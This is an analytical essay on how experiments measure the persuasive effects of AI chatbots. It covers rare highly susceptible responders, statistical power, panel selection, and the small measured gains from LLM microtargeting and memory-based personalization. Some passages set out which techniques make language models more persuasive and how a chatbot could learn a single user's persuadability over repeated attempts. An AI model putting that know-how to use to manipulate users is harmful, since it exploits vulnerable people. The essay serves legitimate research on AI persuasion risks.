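Jun and Lee are also concerned about a measure that DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced in 2007 to study how Fox News affected voting. Local cable companies offered the channel in some towns but not in others. The measure divides the difference in the Republican vote between the two kinds of town by the difference in viewing, then scales the result up to exclude people who would have voted Republican anyway. If offering the channel raises viewing by 10 percentage points and the Republican vote from 50 to 50.5 percent, the measure gives a persuasion rate of 10 percent. But the change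 comes entirely from people who watch because the channel is available, and they may be unusually receptive to it. If everyone watched, the rate for the whole population could be as low as 1 percent. Similarly, a chatbot's effect on people who chose to use it may differ from its effect on everyone else.

### Comparing the spread of answers

Answers on a scale contain more information than yes/no answers, because researchers can compare how widely they vary in the treatment and control groups. Suppose that answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 in the control group, leaving aside the limits at 0 and 100. If the message moves everyone up five points, the standard deviation stays at 25. If it moves a tenth of people up fifty points, regardless of where they began, the average effect is still five points, but the variance (the square of the standard deviation) rises by 0.1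 × 0.9 × 50², or 225, from 625 to 850. The standard deviation is then about 29.

The table compares these cases with one in which the message moves only one person in a thousand. The last column shows roughly how many people each group would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting the wider spread, if the control group's answers form a bell curve.

| Who moves | Average effect | Standard deviation after the message | People needed in each group |
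|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 5 points | 5 | 25 | no difference to detect |
| One in ten, by 50 points | 5 | 29.2 | 370 |
| One in a thousand, by 50 points | 0.05 | 25.05 | 2,000,000 |

An ordinary survey experiment can distinguish uniform persuasion from persuasion concentrated in a tenth of the population, but it has almost no chance of detecting persuasion concentrated in a thousandth. If one person in a thousand would respond to a message, a sample of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of including no such person. If only half of the sample receives the message, the chance that no such person receives it is 61 percent.

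Researchers could detect rare responders with far fewer people if they asked about something almost nobody already believes. Suppose one person in 10,000 in the control group believes a chatbot has chosen them for a secret mission, compared with one in 1,000 in the treatment group. The share persuaded must then be between 0.09 and 0.1 percent, which leaves little uncertainty about individual effects. About 11,000 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. On a general agreement scale, by contrast, a few fifty-point changes are hard to distinguish from ordinary differences of opinion.

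Equal spreads also don't prove equal effects. The spread of answers after a message depends both on how much the effects vary and on how they relate to people's starting points. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) notes that if answers vary less in the treatment group than in the control group, the people who started lower must have tended to gain more. A weaker tendency of this kind can exactly offset the variation in effects and leave the spreads equal. In the one-in-ten case, the standard deviation would stay at 25 if the people who moved had started 22.5 points below the average.

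The limits of the scale make such cancellations likely in persuasion experiments, although Boileau and colleagues expect them to be uncommon in general. On a 100-point scale, only someone who starts at 50 or below can move up 50 points. If the average is 50 and the tenth who respond are a random selection of people below it, the standard deviation rises only to about 25.5. Detecting that increase would take nearly 19,000 people in each group instead of 370.

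Researchers can partly get around this by comparing the full distribution of answers in the treatment and control groups. *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014) describes a test of whether the treatment group's answers look like the control group's answers with a constant added. The test can detect a cluster of people at the top of the scale even if the overall spread has barely changed. It requires no assumption about what the variation looks like, which is useful because treatment effects can vary in many ways.

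Finding that effects vary is easier than measuring how much they vary. *Beyond Conditional Averages* (2022) explains that measuring the variation requires an untestable assumption about how each person's effect relates to the answer they would have given without the message. In the one-in-ten case, the true standard deviation of individual effects is 15 points, but the two groups' standard deviations of 25 and 29.2 are compatible with any value between 4 and 54.

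Limits on the share of people who moved in a given direction are just as wide. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) derives the tightest possible limits for outcomes on a scale, correcting earlier ones by Fan and Park, and Kallus gives a version that takes recorded traits into account. Suppose that answers in both groups form bell curves with a standard deviation of 25, and that the treatment group's curve is centred five points higher. Researchers would see this if everyone moved up five points, but also if as many as 92 percent of people moved down slightly and the other 8 percent moved up a lot. Hardly anyone would believe the second account, but rejecting it requires a judgement about how persuasion works, because both accounts fit the data equally well.

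### Searching for the people who respond

Most researchers who look for variation test whether a message's effect differs between groups, a difference statisticians call an interaction. Such tests need very large samples. With a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs about 800 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point average effect. To have the same chance of detecting a 2.5-point difference between the effects on two equal halves of the sample, it needs about 12,500. This is the 16-fold increase mentioned earlier, and it occurs because the difference is half the size of the average effect and its estimate has twice the standard error.

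Many real differences are probably smaller. Von Hippel and Schuetze report that the median published interaction in psychology is 0.05 standard deviations, or 1.25 points in this example. Detecting it would take about 50,000 people. They cite an estimate that a typical psychology study would have only an 18 percent chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations. A small experiment that finds no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats is therefore weak evidence that they respond alike.

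Statistically significant differences are also often false. If researchers test equal numbers of real and non-existent interactions, with an 18 percent chance of detecting each real one, about 22 percent of their significant results will be false. With an 80 percent chance, the figure falls to 6 percent. Across four large replication projects, only one in five interactions replicated, compared with half of main effects. Von Hippel and Schuetze also describe a Tennessee experiment in which small classes appeared to help black pupils twice as much as white pupils (0.31 against 0.15 standard deviations). Many researchers reported that the benefit was larger for black pupils, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

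Researchers can also use software to search for groups that respond differently. One method, the causal forest, repeatedly divides participants by their recorded traits, looking for the divisions where the effect differs most. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* recommends such methods for exploration, partly because they leave researchers less freedom to choose which comparisons to report. But Boileau and colleagues cite evidence that searches across many traits often miss real differences and report false ones. Software also can't find a group if the survey didn't record its defining trait or the sample includes only a handful of its members. If one person in a thousand belongs to a group, a sample of 10,000 would include about ten members, and only about five of them would receive the message.

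Researchers can learn about individuals without knowing which traits matter by testing the same people repeatedly. *Identifying and Measuring Treatment-Effect Heterogeneity across Sites through Within-Site Randomization* (2026) explains that, in experiments at many sites, having both treatment and control participants at each site lets researchers measure how much the effect varies between sites beyond what the sites' recorded characteristics explain. They cannot do this if each site receives only one condition. In a persuasion experiment, each person could take the place of a site, and the issues they consider could take the place of the participants.

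For example, 3,500 people might each rate 20 policies after reading arguments for a random ten of them. A person's average rating of those ten minus their average rating of the other ten estimates how far arguments move that person. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, this estimate would have a standard error of about 11 points, far too large to tell whether a particular person is persuadable. But if people's true susceptibility had a standard deviation of 3 points, the estimates would vary slightly more than they would by chance alone, and 3,500 people would usually be enough to detect the difference.

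Researchers who skip this comparison with chance can badly overestimate how much people differ. Von Hippel and Schuetze illustrate this with the estimated effects of 92 Texas teacher-training programmes on pupils' test scores. The best and worst programmes seemed to differ from the average by nearly 0.2 standard deviations, but estimation error accounted for about three-quarters of the variation between programmes. They also mention researchers who had to retract a study reporting individual differences in response to antidepressants, and whose reanalysis found no clear evidence of such differences.

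Gelman and colleagues note that when people are tested repeatedly, the order in which they meet the conditions can affect the results, and someone who has just read nine arguments may read the tenth differently. These tests also measure responses to short messages, so they would not identify as susceptible someone who resists every message but would gradually give way over months of conversation with a chatbot.

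### Imagining the distribution of effects first

Since data alone leave so many possibilities open, researchers have to decide which are plausible. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, recommend doing this before running an experiment. They suggest starting with the effect a treatment would have on a person if it worked as intended, then imagining a range of smaller effects and the share of people it would not affect at all. As a default, they suggest assuming that half of people are unaffected by direct interventions in medicine and social science, and 90 percent by marketing, which most people ignore.

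A conversation with a chatbot might move someone by twenty points when it works as intended. Under the default assumptions, half of people would not move, and the effects on the rest would form a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of ten points. The average effect would be five points, but about 8 percent of all people would move more than twenty points, and another 8 percent would move in the opposite direction. If these effects were unrelated to people's starting points, the standard deviation of answers would rise from 25 to about 26.5. Researchers could test these assumptions, because an experiment with roughly 2,500 people in each group could usually detect that increase.

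Gelman and colleagues apply the method to an earlier survey by Gelman and Yotam Margalit. It examined how knowing someone in a social group, such as gay or recently unemployed people, affects opinions on related issues. The estimated effects were surprisingly small, mostly 0.05 to 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Effects of this size could arise if a third of people already held strong negative views, a third held strong positive views and only a third were open to change. If 40 percent of that last third moved up one point, 10 percent moved down one point and the rest did not move, the average effect across everyone would be 0.1. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that several of these numbers are arbitrary and do not claim that researchers can accurately predict an effect this way.

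The method works best for correcting overoptimistic guesses about average effects. It is less helpful for rare responders, because the default assumptions leave them out and including them would barely change the average. Moving one person in 10,000 by fifty points adds only 0.005 points to the average. A researcher who wants to include such people in the imagined distribution needs evidence about them from a source other than survey experiments.

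### Who is missing from paid online panels

All of these methods describe only the people who took part. Experiments on convenience samples, such as paid online workers, tend to find average effects similar to those in nationally representative samples. To understand why, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) examined 27 pairs of original survey experiments and replications, with 101,745 responses in total. One explanation they considered is that effects vary little between people. Another is that effects vary a good deal, but for reasons unrelated to whether someone joins a convenience sample.

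Either explanation would justify using paid panels to estimate average effects, but neither would show that the panels include the people most at risk from a chatbot. Even nationally representative samples consist of people who agree to answer surveys. Someone who is in the middle of a psychotic episode, or who spends most of the day talking to a chatbot, is probably less likely than others to fill in a questionnaire about tax policy. Children are usually absent too, and all 76,977 people in the large British study of AI persuasion were adults.

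If people who would respond strongly make up one in 1,000 of the population but are only one-fifth as likely as others to join a panel, they make up about one in 5,000 of its members. A sample of 1,000 then has an 82 percent chance of containing none. Matching the panel to the population by age, sex and region would not fix this unless those traits explained why such people stay away. A larger panel recruited in the same way would include more of them but still make them look five times rarer than they are.

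## How much is gained by tailoring a message to the person

Survey experiments can miss the few people whom a chatbot affects most, but they can measure how much a persuader gains on average by adapting the message. As a formula, this tailoring gain is the average effect of each person's best message minus that of the single best message for everyone:

tailoring gain = meanᵢ [ maxₘ effect(*i*, *m*) ] − maxₘ [ meanᵢ effect(*i*, *m*) ]

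Here meanᵢ is the average over people, and maxₘ is the highest value among the available messages. The table applies the formula to two invented electorates, each split into two equal-sized groups. Within each group, everyone responds the same way.

| | Message A | Message B | Better message for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First electorate:** Democrats | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Republicans | 2 | 4 | 4 |
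| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Second electorate:** group 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the first electorate, either message moves the average person 3 points if everyone receives it. Sending A to the Democrats and B to the Republicans moves everyone 4 points, so tailoring gains 1 point. In the second electorate, tailoring gains nothing, because group 1 moves 9 points and group 2 moves 1 point whichever message they receive. Targeting still helps there, because a campaign that can reach only half the voters moves them 9 points each if it chooses group 1 and 1 point each if it chooses group 2.

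As the example of Ann and Ben showed, susceptibility has no bearing on which message suits someone best, so it drops out of the formula, leaving

tailoring gain = meanᵢ [ maxₘ (strength(*m*) + fit(*i*, *m*)) ] − maxₘ strength(*m*)

A small measured gain from tailoring is compatible with a highly susceptible minority. If the 2 percent in the concentrated case moved fifty points whichever message they received, tailoring would add nothing.

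Tailoring may not help even when messages affect groups differently. Suppose message A moves Democrats 6 points and Republicans 4, while B moves Democrats 2 and Republicans 3. B works better on Republicans than on Democrats, but A is the better message for both groups, so the persuader should send A to everyone. Tailoring helps only if the best message differs from person to person. Parallel persuasion makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

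The formula also assumes the persuader knows which message suits whom. In the first electorate, a campaign that misjudged a quarter of its voters' parties would move people 3.5 points on average, losing half the gain from tailoring. If it guessed no better than chance, it would gain nothing. When one message is stronger than the other, a campaign that tailors on bad guesses can do worse than one that sends the stronger message to everyone. Experiments measure the gain a particular persuader achieved, which can be negative.

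### Experiments that found little to gain

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) came close to measuring the gain as defined here. According to MIT News's *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, in 2022 they showed more than 23,000 Americans either basic information about a policy (a citizenship bill or universal basic income) or one of many video advertisements about it. A machine-learning model then used the responses to predict which advertisement would work best on each kind of person. In a second phase, more than 5,000 new participants saw basic information, a randomly chosen advertisement, the best performer from the first phase, or the advertisement the model picked for them.

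Choosing each person's advertisement by a single attribute, such as party, was up to 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best-performing one. If the best advertisement moved people 3 points, tailoring would add up to about 2 more. But the advantage differed substantially between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment about a less common kind of campaign. *Political micro targeting peril or fizzer*, a note by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the researchers as finding no evidence that choosing different issues for different people beat giving everyone one pretested advertisement.

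Matching messages on several attributes, such as ideology, age and moral values, was no more persuasive than matching on one. There may have been little more to gain, or the model may have had too little data to find the gain. If 20,000 people were spread over 20 advertisements and every combination of four yes/no traits, about 60 people with each combination would see each advertisement. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, each group's average would have a standard error of about 3 points, which is as large as most of the effects. A model can pool information across groups, but it would still have trouble estimating small differences between them.

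A language model doesn't need such data, because it can write a new message for each reader from general knowledge. Hackenburg and Margetts tested this in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, such as age, occupation and party, and had GPT-4 write each reader a 200-word message on one of four issues. The message drew on up to nine true facts, up to nine false ones, or none. The table shows how many points each kind of message moved support, compared with a control group that read nothing.

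| Issue | True facts | False facts | No facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| All four, weighted by precision | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The untailored messages did best overall, although their lead over the correctly tailored ones could be due to chance (P = 0.23). The lead was statistically significant on China and NATO. The reported figures imply an average gain from tailoring of between about −3.6 and +0.9 points. Each additional personal attribute used for tailoring added 0.13 points, an amount indistinguishable from zero, and no single attribute was more useful than the others. The only group difference Hackenburg and Margetts found was that tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 or older than on younger people.

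The NATO result suggests that true facts worked better than false ones, but that the instruction to use any facts did more harm than good. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe. They also suggest that training on human ratings may lead it to reduce a varied group, such as Democrats, to its most common opinion, making its tailored messages seem stereotyped. They tested only one model with one style of prompt, and their participants leaned liberal.

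Conversation gives a model more information for tailoring its messages. Hackenburg and colleagues personalized models in three ways in their British experiments, which covered 19 models and 707 issues. The simplest was to put the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it into the model's instructions. The other two also used nine demographic and political facts about the participant. In one, the researchers trained the model on earlier conversations that came with this information. In the other, a second model used it to choose the most persuasive of several candidate replies. Across all three methods, personalization added 0.43 points (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any of the studies. The table compares this with other changes the researchers tested.

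| Change | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o, which differ in their later training | 3.50 |
| Second model choosing the most persuasive reply, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to persuade | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| Second model choosing the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.63 |
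| Personalization | 0.43 |

These comparisons involve different models and studies, so the order is approximate. Some other changes did not beat personalization. Training open-source models to imitate persuasive conversations added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. Telling models to recast the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, itself a kind of tailoring, made them less persuasive than simply telling them to persuade.

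The 0.43-point estimate probably understates how much adapting to the listener matters in conversation. Every model could read and respond to what the participant wrote, whether or not it had received personal data beforehand, so the estimate measures only what the advance data adds. It is a good guide to what a campaign would gain by buying voter data, but not to how much of a chatbot's effect comes from responding to the person.

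Argyle and colleagues' two American experiments, described earlier, compared generic and tailored messages and found no clear difference. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) concludes from them that any advantage of microtargeting is extremely small. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because the experiments were too small to detect a one-point gain, which would have increased the messages' effect by a quarter or more.

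### Finding a better message for everyone

A campaign can also improve its results by testing messages and sending everyone the best one. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this could achieve, using 146 experiments in which the company Swayable tested 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns, mostly Democratic, on more than 500,000 people. The data include every experiment Swayable ran for these campaigns, so the results aren't skewed by researchers publishing only their successes. However, several of the paper's researchers have a financial interest in Swayable.

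In the 2018 elections, the average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 points, and the advertisements' true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. In 2020 the figures were 1.2 and 0.5 points for lower offices, and 0.8 and 0.3 for the presidential race. Averaged over the experiments, the standard deviation was about half the average effect, so it wasn't unusual for an advertisement to be 50 percent more effective than average. Hewitt and colleagues couldn't reliably use features such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts to predict which advertisements would be more effective, and what worked in one election often failed in the next.

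They then simulated campaigns that spend part of their budget on testing, assuming that untested advertising costs $200 per vote and that differences between advertisements shrink in proportion to their average effect outside surveys. Testing gained 1,581 extra votes for a campaign with $1 million and 15,197 for one with $5 million. Without testing, those budgets would buy 5,000 and 25,000 votes, so the gains are about 32 and 61 percent.

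That gain from testing requires no knowledge of individual voters, so researchers can easily mistake it for a gain from tailoring. The passage that Gilbert + Tobin quotes also reports that microtargeting clearly beat a campaign that used neither testing nor targeting, but the microtargeted campaign used both. The 70 percent gain doesn't have this problem because it was measured against the best-tested advertisement.

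### Studies that found a gain

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, looked at personality instead of demographics. In four studies of 440 to 804 people, each British participant rated the persuasiveness of ten political advertisements from 1 to 5 and answered questions measuring openness to experience, the trait of seeking out new ideas. A language model estimated how strongly each advertisement would appeal to open people, and the researchers tested whether ratings fell as the mismatch between person and advertisement grew.

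Ratings fell as the mismatch between advertisement and person grew. For real Facebook advertisements, each additional standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 in one study and 0.08 in another. The drop was 0.03 for advertisements that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit more or less open people, and 0.01 for versions by the older GPT-3, which was not statistically significant. Simchon and colleagues simulated the effect of real advertisements on 100,000 people and found that going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would move 2,490 more of them above the midpoint of the scale. They describe this as people who "would now be expected to be persuaded", but the scale measures how persuasive people found an advertisement, and someone can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their mind.

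In the blog post *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford plotted the same data. He found that ratings differed most between people, less between advertisements, and much less again between matched and mismatched versions. An advertisement's fit with the person therefore mattered much less than its strength. The large differences between people may reflect susceptibility, but they may also reflect how generously people use a rating scale. These studies had no control group, which could have separated the two.

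Lewandowsky, one of the researchers, argues in slides hosted by CWI, a Dutch research institute, that small effects matter at scale. A correlation of *r* = 0.1 is about as large as the effect of antihistamines on a runny nose. This is a fair answer to the charge that the effect is negligible. But the effects of the alternatives also grow with scale. In the opening example, one point moved about 10,000 in a million people across the midpoint. At that rate, personalization, at 0.43 points, would move about 4,300, while the instruction to use facts would move nearly 23,000.

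The effect of matching also seems hard to remove. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) compared targeted and non-targeted political messages, with and without a pop-up warning, in three studies reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. The targeted messages were still more persuasive when people saw the warning.

Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT match messages to people's personality or political ideology in marketing, politics and health. According to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), the matched messages did significantly better than non-personalized ones, both on ratings and on measures such as willingness to pay or donate. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), Salvi and colleagues (2025) reported that a personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than human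 opponents on a wide range of political topics. That comparison doesn't show how much personalization helped, because GPT-4 might have been more persuasive than people without it, as later models have been.

The largest body of evidence for a gain comes from older research. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues (2022) combined 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motivations, and Simchon and colleagues give the average effect as *r* = 0.17. For two groups of equal size, that is about 0.35 standard deviations, more than three times what Coppock counts as a small persuasive effect. This average could be too high if researchers tend not to report weak results. It also combines effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and the motivations studied may be closer to people's reasons for acting than age or party is.

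### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare tailored messages with. In the earlier invented case, message A moves Democrats 6 points and Republicans 4, while B moves Democrats 2 and Republicans 3. A researcher who calls A the Democratic message and B the Republican one would find a clear benefit from matching, since matched messages move people 4.5 points on average and mismatched ones 3. But sending A to everyone would move people 5 points on average. Simchon and colleagues compared matched messages with mismatched ones, while Hackenburg and Margetts compared matched messages with both mismatched and untailored ones. As in the example, Hackenburg and Margetts found that matched messages did better than mismatched ones and worse than untailored ones, although neither overall difference was statistically significant.

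Some studies have no untailored condition. Yazan and colleagues note that every conversation in Costello and colleagues' study of conspiracy beliefs was personalized, so the study can't show how much personalization contributed. They also report that Lin and colleagues, who studied AI persuasion in elections, first identified personalization as the most effective strategy in an after-the-fact analysis of three experiments. A fourth experiment, which included people who received no personalized answers, found no significant difference.

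The measured gain from tailoring also depends on the outcome chosen. Simchon and colleagues defend their use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which self-reported persuasion correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. The measures are therefore only loosely related, with one accounting for about 17 percent of the variation in the other. Tailoring may improve how a message feels without making it more effective. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, readers of correctly tailored messages were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of untailored ones to say that the message would appeal to someone somewhat similar to themselves, but their opinions moved no further. Matz and colleagues' results on paying and donating are harder to explain in this way, since those outcomes are closer to behaviour.

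The gain also depends on the topic. It differed between the two policies in Tappin and colleagues' study and between issues in Hackenburg and Margetts's. Yazan and colleagues report that, in Salvi and colleagues' study, personalization worked on weak and moderate opinions but not on strong ones. If that is right, studies of unfamiliar products or policies should find larger gains than studies of party politics. Messages about renewable energy could do little because support was already extremely high before anyone read them.

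Many studies are also too small to detect a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a difference of 0.43 points takes about 53,000 people in each group, though far fewer if researchers measure opinions beforehand and adjust for them. A study of a few hundred people will usually miss a gain this small, and if it does report a significant gain, the estimate will be many times too large.

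The studies also differ in how they determined which messages suit which people. Tappin and colleagues trained their model on the measured responses of 23,000 people. Hackenburg and Margetts relied on GPT-4's general knowledge, and its predictions were not good enough. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that commercial advertisers have an advantage because a platform can record whether someone bought a product, while political campaigns rarely learn whether a voter changed their mind. On this account, the amount of feedback a persuader gets from people limits tailoring more than the number of facts it holds about them.

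### Whether months of memory would change the answer

These experiments may understate the value of personalization, because they gave the persuader only a handful of facts about a stranger, while a chatbot may remember months of someone's conversations. Yazan and colleagues cite an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring to demographics shouldn't work on people who attach little importance to them, and that personality or moral values would be more useful. In an interview for the Oxford Internet Institute's *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns*, Kobi Hackenburg says that more intimate data, such as estimated personality or browsing history, seem unlikely to add much in the setting he studied. The British experiments support him somewhat, because the models there had each participant's own reasons for their opinion, which probably reveal more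 about that opinion than browsing history would.

Akbulut and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the Google DeepMind manipulation experiments, but with the same first author) tested memory more directly. They asked 992 people to discuss relationships, such as how to set boundaries or repair a friendship, with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, a second group's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third group's received no information about them. Participants rated both personalized versions as much more personalized than the plain one.

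Participants' behaviour changed less. They felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more competent and useful, but this happened equally in all three groups. After the first session, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the plain group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The memory version had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, so the instruction to personalize probably put people off, rather than the personal data. The estimates imply that by the fifth day the gap had roughly halved for the questionnaire version and shrunk by about a quarter for the memory version, though this could be chance.

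Some results suggested that memory might matter more over a longer period. The rate at which people revealed personal information rose faster with the memory version. In a task at the end of the study, people who had used that version also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions, though not more of its impossible ones. This last result is exploratory and may not hold up. The study was designed to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could not have detected a gain as small as the one in the British experiments. It also lasted only five days, so it cannot show what happens over months, and it did not measure whether the chatbot changed anyone's opinion on an issue.

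Yazan and colleagues measured changes in judgement on a task where nobody had a prior opinion. Their 407 British participants read about a fictional flood barrier and the budget that experts recommended for its risks. They then talked with an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, that argued the experts had exaggerated. Some assistants explained their points through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, which the researchers call contextualization. Others were warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, and some did both. The arguments were the same in every version.

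The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts most. Contextualization alone and warmth alone each weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. With both features, the effect was about 3.6 points weaker than with the plain version, a difference that could be chance. Neither feature detectably changed what people decided. In every version, between 54 and 60 percent of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

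This experiment tests a narrow and rather clumsy kind of personalization. The assistant said it was basing its explanation on the person's background, which may have made it seem manipulative, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts had told GPT-4 to hide what it knew. The contextualized answers were also about 21 words longer, and their analogies added nothing to the argument. The separate effects of contextualization and warmth were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for length and readability. But both features had changed the text's length and readability, so the adjustment can't establish what caused the effects.

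The difference between tailoring style and tailoring content may explain more. Yazan and colleagues cite one study in which AI explanations that matched people's own criteria for a decision raised agreement with the AI in two of three tasks. They cite another in which a chatbot that imitated its users' dialect made them rely on it less. Imitating how people speak or mentioning their hobbies does not give them a better reason to change their mind, but a point about something they already care about might. Memory would help a persuader mainly by supplying such points. In the British experiments, models given people's own reasons were slightly more persuasive, but those reasons were only a few sentences on a topic the participant hadn't chosen.

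A chatbot that remembers its users could also learn what works on someone by trying different approaches, as in the MERIT design described at the start, but feedback from a single person is noisy. Suppose a chatbot tries two kinds of argument on one user, fifty times each, and the change in the user's opinion after each attempt varies for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 15 points. The estimated difference between the two kinds would have a standard error of 3 points, so the chatbot could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more, far larger than the gains in the experiments above. The average change over all hundred attempts would have a standard error of 1.5 points, though the chatbot would also need to know how much the user's opinions drift when nobody is trying to persuade them. On these assumptions, the chatbot would learn how persuadable someone is in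 general sooner than it learned which arguments suit them, and knowing how persuadable someone is helps with targeting even when tailoring gains nothing.

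## Whether some people are easier to persuade or only more exposed

Knowing how persuadable someone is helps a persuader only if people differ in persuadability. Two people can change their opinions by the same amount, one because they are easily persuaded and the other because they have heard the same argument many times. The table shows two invented groups of ten people, on the assumption that the effects of repeated messages add up without fading.

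| | Messages received | Points moved per message | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unequal exposure:** each of nine people | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The tenth person | 41 | 1 | 41 |
| **Unequal susceptibility:** each of nine people | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| The tenth person | 5 | 8.2 | 41 |

Both groups receive 50 messages and move 50 points in total, and the tenth person accounts for 82 percent of the movement in each. A researcher who saw only the last column could not tell the groups apart. The average effect in a single-message experiment would not distinguish them either, because it would be one point in both.

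Different remedies would work for the two groups. Limiting everyone to five messages would cut the first group's total from 50 points to 14 and leave the second group's unchanged. Helping the tenth person resist as well as the others do would cut the second group's total to 10 points but leave the first group's unchanged, because its tenth person already resists as well as anyone.

Susceptibility and exposure can also go together. Suppose nine people each receive 4 messages and move 0.8 points per message, while the tenth receives 14 messages and moves 2.8 points per message. The group still receives 50 messages, and one message would still move the average person one point. But the total change is 68 points, and the tenth person accounts for 39 of them. In general,

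average change = average susceptibility × average exposure + covariance of susceptibility and exposure

with susceptibility in points per message. The covariance is positive when people who move further per message also receive more messages. Here it is 1.8, so the average change is 1 × 5 + 1.8 = 6.8 points. Someone who multiplied an experiment's average effect by the average number of messages would predict 5 points, and would be wrong by more than a quarter.

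### The search for a persuadable type

In the 1950s, psychologists at Yale looked for a general trait of persuasibility. Janis and Hovland (1959), in *An Overview of Persuasibility Research*, distinguished "bound" traits, which make people receptive to a particular kind of message, from traits that make them receptive to any message. A bound trait may concern the topic, as when people with strong aggressive needs accept arguments for punishing offenders. It may also concern the speaker. In a 1957 study they cite, students influenced more by authority figures had higher self-confidence and stronger authoritarian tendencies than students influenced more by their peers.

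Unbound traits would matter whatever the message, speaker or setting. Janis and Hovland imagined predicting a person's response from personal attributes, with a separate equation for each class of message. An unbound trait would have a sizeable weight in every equation, while a bound trait would have a large weight in some and little or none in others. In the terms used here, unbound traits produce susceptibility and bound traits produce fit. Janis and Hovland also excluded cases in which someone only pretends to agree, a useful caution for any study that relies on what people tell a persuader.

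In the same volume, Janis and Peter Field reported a test in which high-school students read arguments on several unrelated topics. Students who changed their minds on one topic were somewhat more likely to change them on others, but the correlations were mostly weak. This suggests at most a modest general trait, though a real trait would also produce weak correlations if each measurement were noisy. If susceptibility had a standard deviation of 3 points, and a person's change on any one topic also varied for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 15 points, the changes on two topics would correlate at 9/(9 + 225), or about 0.04. Each person's average changes over two separate sets of 20 topics would correlate at about 0.44.

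William McGuire offered another reason why a persuadable type might be hard to find. He argued in the late 1960s that a message changes someone's mind only if the person first takes it in and then accepts it. In his account, traits such as intelligence and self-esteem help people take in a message but also help them resist it. The table gives invented probabilities for people with different levels of self-esteem.

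| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking the message in | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance of accepting it, once taken in | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chance of changing their mind | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

People with moderate self-esteem are the most persuadable. If the low, moderate and high self-esteem groups were the same size, the correlation between self-esteem and persuasion would be zero, even though self-esteem affects both whether people take in a message and whether it then persuades them. The pattern also depends on how difficult the message is. If it were so simple that everyone had a 0.9 chance of taking it in, the chances of changing their minds would be 0.81, 0.54 and 0.27 for the low, moderate and high groups, and people with low self-esteem would be the easiest to persuade. If it were so difficult that the groups' chances of taking it in were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9,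 people with high self-esteem would be the easiest to persuade.

Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood tested McGuire's account in a 1992 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, *Self-esteem and intelligence affect influenceability*. People with moderate self-esteem changed their minds more than people with low or high self-esteem, as the account predicts. Less intelligent people were easier to influence than more intelligent people, which fits the account if the messages were easy enough for nearly everyone to follow. But the account is hard to refute unless researchers also measure how much of each message people took in, because it can fit persuasion that rises, falls or peaks in the middle as a trait increases.

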